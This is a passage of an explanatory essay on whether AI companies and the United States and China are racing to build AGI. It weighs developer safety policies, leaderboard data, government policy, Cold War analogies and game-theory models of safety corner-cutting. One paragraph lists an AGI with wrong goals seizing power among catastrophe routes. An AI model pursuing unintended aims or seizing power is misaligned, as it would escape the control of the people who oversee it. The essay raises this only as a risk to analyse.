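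These two policies are the best evidence that competition affects safety decisions. A company that is racing will avoid rules that slow it down, and Anthropic removed one partly for that reason. But Anthropic said it feared falling too far behind to matter, and a company can fear that without needing to come first.

### Have they actually given up safety for speed?

A rule that permits risky releases is weaker evidence of a race than an actual risky release. In April 2025, The Decoder cited reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews could mean less care, but companies can also shorten them by automating tests and reusing safeguards from earlier models.

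GPT-5.3 Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts claimed OpenAI had released it without the required safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for models that could also operate independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3 Codex had not been shown to do.

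Both sides can find support in the framework. Its table lists safeguards against misalignment as a requirement for large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability, with no further condition. The next column mentions working independently as part of its description of the risk. OpenAI chose the reading that let it go ahead, on the same day that Anthropic launched a competing model. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's launch affected the choice.

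Developers also sacrificed time and resources for safety in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, although the monitoring needs about 20% more computing power. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead. He is describing his own company, but OpenAI's monitoring uses real resources, and a company that cared only about speed wouldn't adopt it voluntarily. However, the definition of a race includes the word "mainly", so a company could make some of these sacrifices and still be racing.

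### What is being first worth?

New AI models now overtake the leading one quickly, which suggests that being first is not decisive. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 had the top score on its capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no later model has led for as long as four months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

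On these figures, being first seems to bring little, though they may understate the benefit because they count models rather than companies. When OpenAI replaces its own best model, the old model's time at the top ends even though OpenAI still leads. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for models on general release, so it omits Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners.

| New leader | Company | Released | Score | Days until the next leader |
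|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | Still leading in mid-June |

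The lead passed from one model to another six times in less than nine months, but OpenAI lost it only once, to Google for 23 days. The number of changes is therefore a poor measure of whether a company can stay ahead.

But OpenAI's lead was often tiny. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 161.0, only 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the frontier moves that far in about a week. Epoch AI's margin of error for Fable 5 runs from 158 to 169, so the index doesn't reliably show which model was better. Which company leads also depends on the index. In September Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines a different set of tests, put Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

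The scores are consistent with several companies advancing almost together, with OpenAI usually slightly ahead. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by only about four months, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. A lead of a week or two can help a company attract customers, but it is far too short to let the company dominate anyone.

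That could change if the prize depends on recursive self-improvement. Rodriguez gives the example of a company that pauses for a month. Today its competitors would get about a month ahead. If a competitor had fully automated its research and was progressing five times as fast, it would make as much progress in that month as it would in five months at today's pace, and it might still be speeding up. Short leads in 2026 are therefore good evidence that no company has won a decisive advantage so far, but they don't rule out one doing so later.

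Rodriguez's other argument is about ordinary competition. She points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers. That explains why no company wants to slow down first, and the same pressure would exist if AGI were a century away.

### Telling a race from ordinary competition

A company that mainly wants customers will sell its best model as soon as it safely can, but one racing to automate research has a reason to keep the model for its own staff and give them computing power that paying customers would otherwise use. If developers kept their best models to themselves while their revenue suffered and their research sped up, that would be strong evidence of a race.

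A company might pause releases whether or not it is racing to build AGI. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The company loses sales as a result, but whether it would also reach AGI later depends on how much research continues during the pause.

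Companies' reactions to Amodei's proposed speed limit would be another good test. A law against full recursive self-improvement would block a company racing to achieve it, but a company that only wanted customers would have fairly little to lose, because it could keep selling today's products. Anthropic's support for such a limit is evidence that it would rather nobody reached full recursive self-improvement quickly, though a company that doubted it could win the race might also support one.

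OpenAI's competitor clause offers a third test, if it survives the rewrite, because the company has to announce any use of it. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards after a rival's careless release, we would know that competition had made it less careful. What it did next would show more about its motive. A company defending its sales could stop cutting safeguards once its product was competitive again, while a company in a race would have reason to keep cutting them even when it was ahead.

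## Whether the United States and China are racing to AGI

When politicians talk about the AI race, they usually mean one between the United States and China. Governments can do things that no company can, such as cutting off a rival's supply of chips or ordering developers to pool their computers. But neither country has a single aim. We can learn little about the Communist Party's plans from Liang Wenfeng's plans for DeepSeek, or about the White House's from Sam Altman's.

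### What Washington wants to win

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was a call for a race in the strict sense, because it named both a goal and a rival, China. The Commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. It wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

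The Commission cannot make policy, and the Trump administration chose a different goal. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", aims for the United States to have the world's largest AI "ecosystem", so that other countries build on American chips, models and standards. The administration compares this to the space race, but the comparison is poor because a country that leads in market share this year can lose the lead next year.

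Trump's own statements are no more precise. In September 2026 he said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), he dislikes the term "AI" and has proposed "super intelligence" instead. American officials now use "SI" for all AI as a result, so an official who talks about competing in SI may mean ordinary chatbots.

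The administration's actions are more informative. It has resisted calls to slow down and has tried to slow China, as an actor in a race would. Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports.

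Yet the US government licenses sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip that is no longer the company's best. Trump has also suggested that China could buy the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they too are out of date. This policy makes much more sense for a government that wants to stay a step ahead and earn money from exports than for one that expects AGI to decide everything by 2029, because older chips can still train powerful models. Washington is clearly competing for a lead in AI, but apart from the Commission's proposal there is little evidence that AGI is its main aim.

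### Chinese developers who want AGI

Several Chinese developers name AGI as their goal. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, collected their statements in early 2025 for a staged debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". Liang, DeepSeek's founder, said "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Tang Jie of Zhipu said his company aimed to lead the world.

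Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a commercial reason for pursuing AGI. He said that wages make up about half of the world's GDP, so an AI that could do more than 80% of what people can do would create the world's largest industry. Later in 2025 he called superintelligence the ultimate goal.

Not everyone in the industry agrees. Robin Li, who runs Baidu, said the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, backed away from building its own foundation models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks about AGI less than the American industry does.

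A developer may also want AGI without trying to build it first. Of these statements, only Tang's mentions leading anyone, and Chinese executives, like American ones, have investors to win over. DeepSeek and several others also publish their models and many of their methods. A developer that expected the first AGI to bring lasting dominance would have good reason to keep them secret.

But a company that is behind loses little by giving a model away, and doing so can win it users and force the leader to cut its prices. We would learn more if a Chinese developer caught up with the frontier and then stopped publishing. Alibaba never released the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, though it may simply have wanted to charge for the model.

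Money is the weakest part of the case that these companies are racing. In early 2025 Alibaba planned to spend about $52 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon had spent $77.8 billion in 2024. Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI, while Moonshot had received about $1 billion from Alibaba. Some of ChinaTalk's figures are now out of date, since Zhipu and MiniMax have raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange. But American spending has grown too. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced a total of $650 billion for 2026, according to Brookings.

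How much Chinese companies spend depends on what they can afford as well as what they want, so they may be trying as hard to build AGI as competitors that spend more.

### How far behind are they?

The size of China's lag depends on how it is measured. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that Chinese models had lagged American models by an average of seven months on its capabilities index. At the recent pace of progress, seven months corresponds to about eight points on the index, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released seven months apart.

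The shorter lag, four months, is for open-weight models. Most of the strongest are Chinese, but the comparison groups models by how developers release them, not by country.

Single comparisons can make the gap look even smaller. Brookings writes that DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on complex reasoning and on tasks that a model carries out as an agent. V3.2 came out less than four months after GPT-5 and two weeks after Gemini 3 Pro. But nearly matching a model on selected tests is a weaker result than matching it on a broad index, and some of V3.2's performance may come from copying other models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of large-scale "distillation", or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Brookings thinks distillation explains only part of their success, because the Chinese companies have also published real innovations.

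The gap is far wider in chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own. He had an interest in saying this because he was defending export controls, but Chinese companies' efforts to rent American chips abroad suggest that they prefer those chips to domestic ones.

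All the comparisons of models use products that outsiders can test, so an American company that holds back its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is further ahead than the index implies. A short lag is evidence that China could race, but it doesn't establish that China is racing, because companies in an ordinary market also copy the leader as quickly as they can. A developer that relies on distillation needs another developer's model to copy, so distillation alone will never put it ahead.

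### What the Chinese state pays for

China's government has treated AI as a priority for years. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators often render as "artificial general intelligence".

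The Chinese phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI". ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that a couple of months after the Politburo used the phrase, the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, explained it by contrasting AI that does many tasks with AI that does one. The industry ministry then listed the subject in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described were data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

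After DeepSeek's success, the Bank of China announced a larger sum, 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. That money covers robotics, drones, new materials and biomanufacturing as well as AI models, and a state bank that has to avoid losses is unlikely to fund something as risky as an attempt to build AGI.

The Chinese government's main AI policy, "AI Plus", promotes the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets with today's models. Brookings says Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and physical products such as robots and self-driving cars, partly because of these policies and partly because they lack chips. These contests are ordinary competition in the sense used here because none has a finish line, although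 Brookings calls them races.

CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, finds that China is supporting AGI research while spreading AI through society, and warns against concluding that Beijing has lost interest in AGI. It finds that China funds several routes to AGI, while American companies have mostly focused on large language models. Chinese researchers are also working on brain-inspired AI, systems that connect computers to brains, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists consider embodied AI the most likely route to an early form of AGI.

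If those scientists are right, using a robot in a warehouse counts as both adoption and AGI research, so the AI Plus targets do not show that Beijing is uninterested in AGI. CSET's evidence therefore refutes the claim that China only cares about applications, but it does not show that the two countries are racing. A government that funds four routes at once, some of which may take decades, seems more likely to be hedging than expecting a rival to reach AGI in 2028.

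The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate argues that China lacks giant clusters because American export controls have kept the chips out. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them among small data centres that were often half idle. Events since then have favoured the Skeptic. When Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers, and Bessent says Chinese orders have been few. A government that thought AGI was two years away would import every good chip it could and pursue self-reliance later.

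The import limits are evidence against a Chinese sprint to AGI, but we can infer little from them about China's longer-term ambitions, because they would suit a government preparing for a contest of ten or twenty years. Beijing has also accepted delays to keep control. Baidu, for example, showed its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to open it to the public.

ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic in 2025 but said it would change its view if the government or large investors pooled resources and talked differently about AGI. The merger that the AI Futures Project wrongly predicted would have been a sign of this. So the Chinese side of the "race" is a few developers who want AGI and a government that mostly wants AI in factories, hospitals and phones. That could change quickly, because Beijing has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones.

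### Is this a race at all?

Chang Che (2026), in The New Yorker's *There Is No A.I. "Race"*, objects to the constant warnings that Chinese advances would be catastrophic, since "the first to innovate is rarely the one who wins". Britain, for example, put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in 1952, but Boeing came to dominate the market with a plane that arrived six years later. If AI is like this, China's attention to adoption may be worth more than a seven-month lead at the frontier, and the American government would be wrong to care only about the frontier.

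Those who believe in a decisive strategic advantage argue that AGI is unlike an airliner because whoever has it first can stop others from catching up. We can't settle this from history, since nobody has ever built such a technology. But given the history, the burden of proof is on those who think the first to build AGI will win.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by the University of Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Stephen Cave, distinguishes three risks. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, by making it harder to discuss safety openly or to cooperate. It can also help start an actual race, in which developers cut corners. Finally, someone might win such a race, which would give them enormous power.

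In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little good evidence of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence, and that people in American industry and politics use the idea to argue against regulation. OpenAI, for example, has told the American government that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". An interested party can still be right, but the claim that China is racing needs evidence from China. The existing evidence supports the claim much better for a handful of companies than for the state.

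### How a false belief can start a real race

In international relations, a "security dilemma" arises when one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The other country then protects itself too, and both end up worse off than if neither had begun.

Assuming that China is racing to AGI could help start a race. In this scenario, American officials see a strong Chinese model and hear its maker talk about AGI, but they cannot see what Beijing intends. Underestimating a threat seems worse to them than wasting money, so they assume that China is racing, speed up American development and restrict chip sales. Chinese officials, who until then may have cared mainly about using AI in factories, conclude that the United States wants to shut them out of a decisive technology, and they spend more on chips and frontier models. American officials then take the new spending as confirmation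 that their assumption was right.

A small invented example shows how little it takes. Suppose each country scores the possible outcomes like this:

| What a country does | Its score if the rival holds back | Its score if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Races | 6 | 3 |

Suppose the United States and China each score 10 if both hold back and 3 if both race. If only one races, it scores 6 and the other scores 0. If American officials think there is a 60% chance that China is racing, holding back has an expected score of 4.0 (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0) and racing has one of 4.2 (0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3), so they race. If China was holding back, it now does better to race too, because it would score 3 instead of 0. The officials' mistaken belief has then led China to race, and each country scores 3 when it could have scored 10.

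Fear that the winner would gain a decisive advantage makes the error easier to make. If an official scores losing as a disaster, at −20 instead of 0, a 15% chance that China is racing is enough to lead the official to choose racing. Exaggerating what the winner would gain can therefore start a race, just as exaggerating the rival's ambitions can.

The table assumes that each side does better by holding back if the other does too. A leader who valued beating a restrained rival at 12 instead of 6 would race whatever the rival did, even without any misunderstanding between them. "Whoever wins AI, wins" suggests that Trump may see it this way. Better information about Beijing could change the mind of a leader who races only out of fear, but not of one who values winning this highly.

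Edemilson Paraná describes the same spiral in Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026). He argues that American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and that Chinese progress then convinces Washington that it needs more restrictions. Beijing Review is a Chinese state magazine, and China would gain if Americans came to see chip controls as self-defeating. But the first half of the spiral is easy to see in China's spending on its own chip industry, including the $47 billion third round of a state fund.

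The United States has misjudged a rival's progress in this way at least twice.

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. The American army set up the Manhattan Project that summer. In late 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project when he learned that the Germans had given up. Almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested the first bomb that July.

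The Americans on the Manhattan Project had been racing Germany, which had largely given up on building a bomb. Once the project existed, its leaders found other reasons to finish it, including the war with Japan. The Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project, also became a real competitor and tested its own bomb in 1949. This history is an awkward precedent for the Commission, which chose the project as its model.

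The "missile gap" is a closer match for the security dilemma. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, the agencies had used satellite photographs to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the United States was in fact ahead.

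The arms race that Americans had feared in 1957 took place largely after they knew their fear had been mistaken. The Kennedy administration still settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders, now far behind, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 and then quickly built long-range ones. By 1970 they had more long-range missiles than the United States.

A government can also err by trusting a rival too much. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Together with the missile gap, this shows that a guess about a rival's intentions can be badly wrong in either direction. Satellite photographs gave better evidence about Soviet missiles than speeches did, and nobody yet has an equally good view of another country's AI research.

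### Pacing and the Trump–Xi summits

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI, with China's cooperation, and for the United States to keep its chip controls. Officials in Beijing reacted mainly to the controls. According to The Korea Times, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

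Beijing did see risks in AI. That weekend the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article warning that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure. But Beijing had little reason to welcome a slowdown that left the chip controls in place, because it would also preserve America's lead. Trump rejected slowing down because it could help China.

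Talks on narrower subjects went better. The two countries held their first AI dialogue that month as part of trade negotiations, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington on 23–25 September, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but they described the dialogue's subject differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, said both leaders had accepted the term. The announcement by China's state news agency, Xinhua, in *Urgent* (2026) mentions only "artificial intelligence".

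Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, set out his aims on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them. He also said they would keep competing.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip controls. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent then told CNBC that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. This would go further than Xi and President Biden's November 2024 statement, which covered only the use of nuclear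 weapons.

The promise is weak so far. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The closest Chinese confirmation is Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should make sure AI stays under human control but did not specifically mention weapons.

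None of these agreements limits how much computing power either country uses or how fast its developers work, but they could still weaken the security dilemma. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company by accident, a direct channel would give Beijing a chance to explain before Washington treated it as an attack. Sharing test methods could also give each side a more realistic idea of what the other's models can do, though not of what either government intends to do with them. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but the Soviet Union did most of its missile building in the years that followed.

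Taiwan's UDN article *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks, and Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed a more ambitious topic, which was what developers must do before they release a system. If both governments imposed the same requirements, each could slow its own companies a little without giving the other an advantage. They would first have to agree on how to check that the requirements were being met.

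## How a race changes what developers do

The main worry about an AI race is that it would lead developers to cut corners on safety. Even a developer that cares a great deal about safety could do this if it expects a less careful rival to win otherwise. Researchers test this reasoning with game theory. They list what each side can do, score every outcome for each side, and work out what each would choose if it cared only about its own score.

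### Why both sides race

In the simplest model, two actors, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back. Each outcome has a pair of scores, with A's first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these scores to set out the case for racing before they argue against it.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

An actor that races alone gets 4 because it gains a decisive advantage, and the rival it can now dominate gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3 because neither dominates the other. If both race, each gets 2 because either might lose.

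Racing is A's best choice whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two prisoners each betray the other to get a shorter sentence, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet.

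Promises alone don't solve the problem. If developer A promises to hold back and developer B believes it, B still does better by racing than by holding back. A's promise changes B's choice only if B would face a penalty for taking advantage of it.

### When holding back is the best reply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these scores are wrong, mainly because they leave out how dangerous a race would be. They list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. An AGI with the wrong goals could seize power, or a person could use an obedient AGI to do so. A country could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first. Rapid changes could bring down one institution after another, or people could gradually hand so much over to AI that they lose control. Making AI do what its developers intend would remove only the first of these dangers.

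A race leaves less time to deal with all five. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more powerful one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose much of their value if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. Supporters of racing argue that a slowdown would hold back safety researchers too, because they need powerful models to study. That may be true of technical research, but better models will not by themselves produce a treaty between the United States and China.

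Because of these dangers, the two authors cut the score for mutual racing from 2 to 1. This makes a race worse for everyone but changes nobody's choice, because racing still earns 4 instead of 3 against a rival that holds back, and 1 instead of 0 against a rival that races. A warning that everyone will lose a race is therefore a weak argument to an actor who expects the others to race anyway.

The choice changes only when the authors change two other scores. They lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because rivals might steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres before it could dominate them. They raise the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate could share safety research and agree on rules.

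| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side now does best by holding back if its rival does, but it still does best by racing if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together but can each catch a hare alone. The invented scores for the United States and China in the security dilemma discussion had the same structure. It is stable for both sides to hold back or for both to race, and which outcome they reach depends on what they expect of each other.

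According to the paper, only the order of the scores matters, so the argument depends on whether that order is right. Doubts about a decisive advantage only make the lone racer's score equal to the score for mutual restraint, so racing is still never the worse choice. For restraint to be the better choice, the gains from cooperation must also be real.

Danger could also change the order if it threatens an actor that races alone. If we take the original scores literally, a 25% chance of a catastrophe scored at 0 cuts the lone racer's expected score from 4 to 3. Above 25%, an actor does better to hold back if the other does. The case for racing is therefore strongest for someone who believes both that the winner would dominate and that a lone racer could develop AGI fairly safely.

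Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on how to treat a rival that is certain to race. They point out that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, mutual racing should score below 0, and an actor that faces a determined racer would do better to give way. A later paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), adds the simpler objection that a country may lose a race it starts.

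### How much safety can the leader afford?

Developers also choose how careful to be, which a table with two options cannot show. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this choice. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

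A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The follower can overtake only if it gives up slightly more than D in safety compared with the leader. If the leader's safety is s, the follower therefore has two options:

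overtake: score of about s − D

let the leader win: score of s × (1 − e)

Overtaking is worthwhile if s − D is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without making overtaking worthwhile is therefore D/e, or 1 if D/e exceeds 1. This matches the result in the paper.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a score of 0.2. It gets the same score (0.4 × 0.5) by letting the leader win, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower could score almost 0.3 by overtaking, compared with 0.25 by letting the leader win. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

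If the teams are level and there is any enmity between them, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain. Both would be better off if they each took some, but then either could win by being slightly less careful than the other.

A lead of 0.2 in this model means a fifth of what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If dropping them all would save a developer ten months, for example, a two-month lead would count as 0.2. China's average lag of seven months would count as 0.7, so an American leader could be fairly careful even with maximum enmity. Leads of a week or two between American companies would leave time for almost no precautions.

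Yet OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level for much of 2026, and both held models back and paid for extra safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues' model can explain this if the companies feel little enmity toward each other, or if they don't expect the next AI system to decide the whole race. Either explanation suggests they were not in the kind of race Armstrong and colleagues describe.

### More teams and more information

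The same paper gives formulas for the chance of disaster with any number of teams. The table applies them to teams with maximum enmity whose capabilities vary evenly between 0 and 2, so the capability gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
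| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous, partly because the two best are likely to be closer in capability. But when teams know only their own capability, weak teams cut the most corners and rarely win against many others, so extra teams make the race safer if capability matters enough.

Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team without this information can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, so the cut hardly seems worth the risk. If it knows that a rival is just behind, it knows that the cut could decide the race. However, full information can be safer than knowing only one's own capability if enmity is low and capability matters little. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and capabilities vary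 only between 0 and 0.5, the risk for two teams is 67% with full information and 78% if each knows only its own capability.

These results assume that the team with the best score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with a probability:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × gap))

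The gap is the difference between the two scores, and m measures how decisive the race is. With a gap of 0.2, the higher-scoring country wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 88% when m is 10 and almost always when m is 50. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a country's chance of winning by more.

When countries learn about each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. Albert Einstein's regret about the atomic bomb fits the first effect. He said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

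Whether openness would make an AI race safer therefore depends partly on how the technology advances. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one. If AGI mostly requires a larger version of today's models, the developer with the most chips and the fewest precautions has a good chance of winning. If it requires an idea nobody has had yet, luck matters more and skipping precautions helps less.

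The model also covers races in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. The larger the loser's effect on safety compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. Each country's precautions slow only that country but also protect its rival, so each has a reason to leave the precautions to the other.

A big lead doesn't always make a race safe. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing an earlier version of that work, report that a wider gap between bitter rivals increases the risk. By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found that a longer lead always lets the leader be more careful.

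Countries will rarely know exactly how far ahead or behind they are. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often inaccurate. Two countries could each believe they are slightly behind and cut their precautions to catch up.

### Short races and long races

The incentives also depend on how far away the finish is. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers who need W rounds of work to win a prize, B. In each round they also share a smaller benefit, b, such as income from their current products.

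A safe developer pays for its precautions and completes one round's work at a time. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and works s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out all its gains. A race is short if B/W, the prize divided by the number of rounds, is much larger than b, and long if B/W is much smaller than b.

Suppose the prize is 10,000, a safe developer needs 100 rounds to reach it, and an unsafe one works 1.5 times as fast. The table shows a developer's average gain per round from the prize alone, after allowing for setbacks.

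| Chance of a setback | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |

At 20%, the developers do better if both are unsafe, because they reach the prize sooner. At 60%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, but they would both do better if neither were unsafe. At 90%, the game becomes a stag hunt.

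More generally, two developers in a short race are better off if both are safe when

p > 1 − 1/s

because two unsafe developers collect the prize s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. To find out which behaviour would spread, Han and colleagues simulated a population of developers who tend to imitate the most successful. Safe behaviour spreads if it earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires

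p > 1 − 1/(3s)

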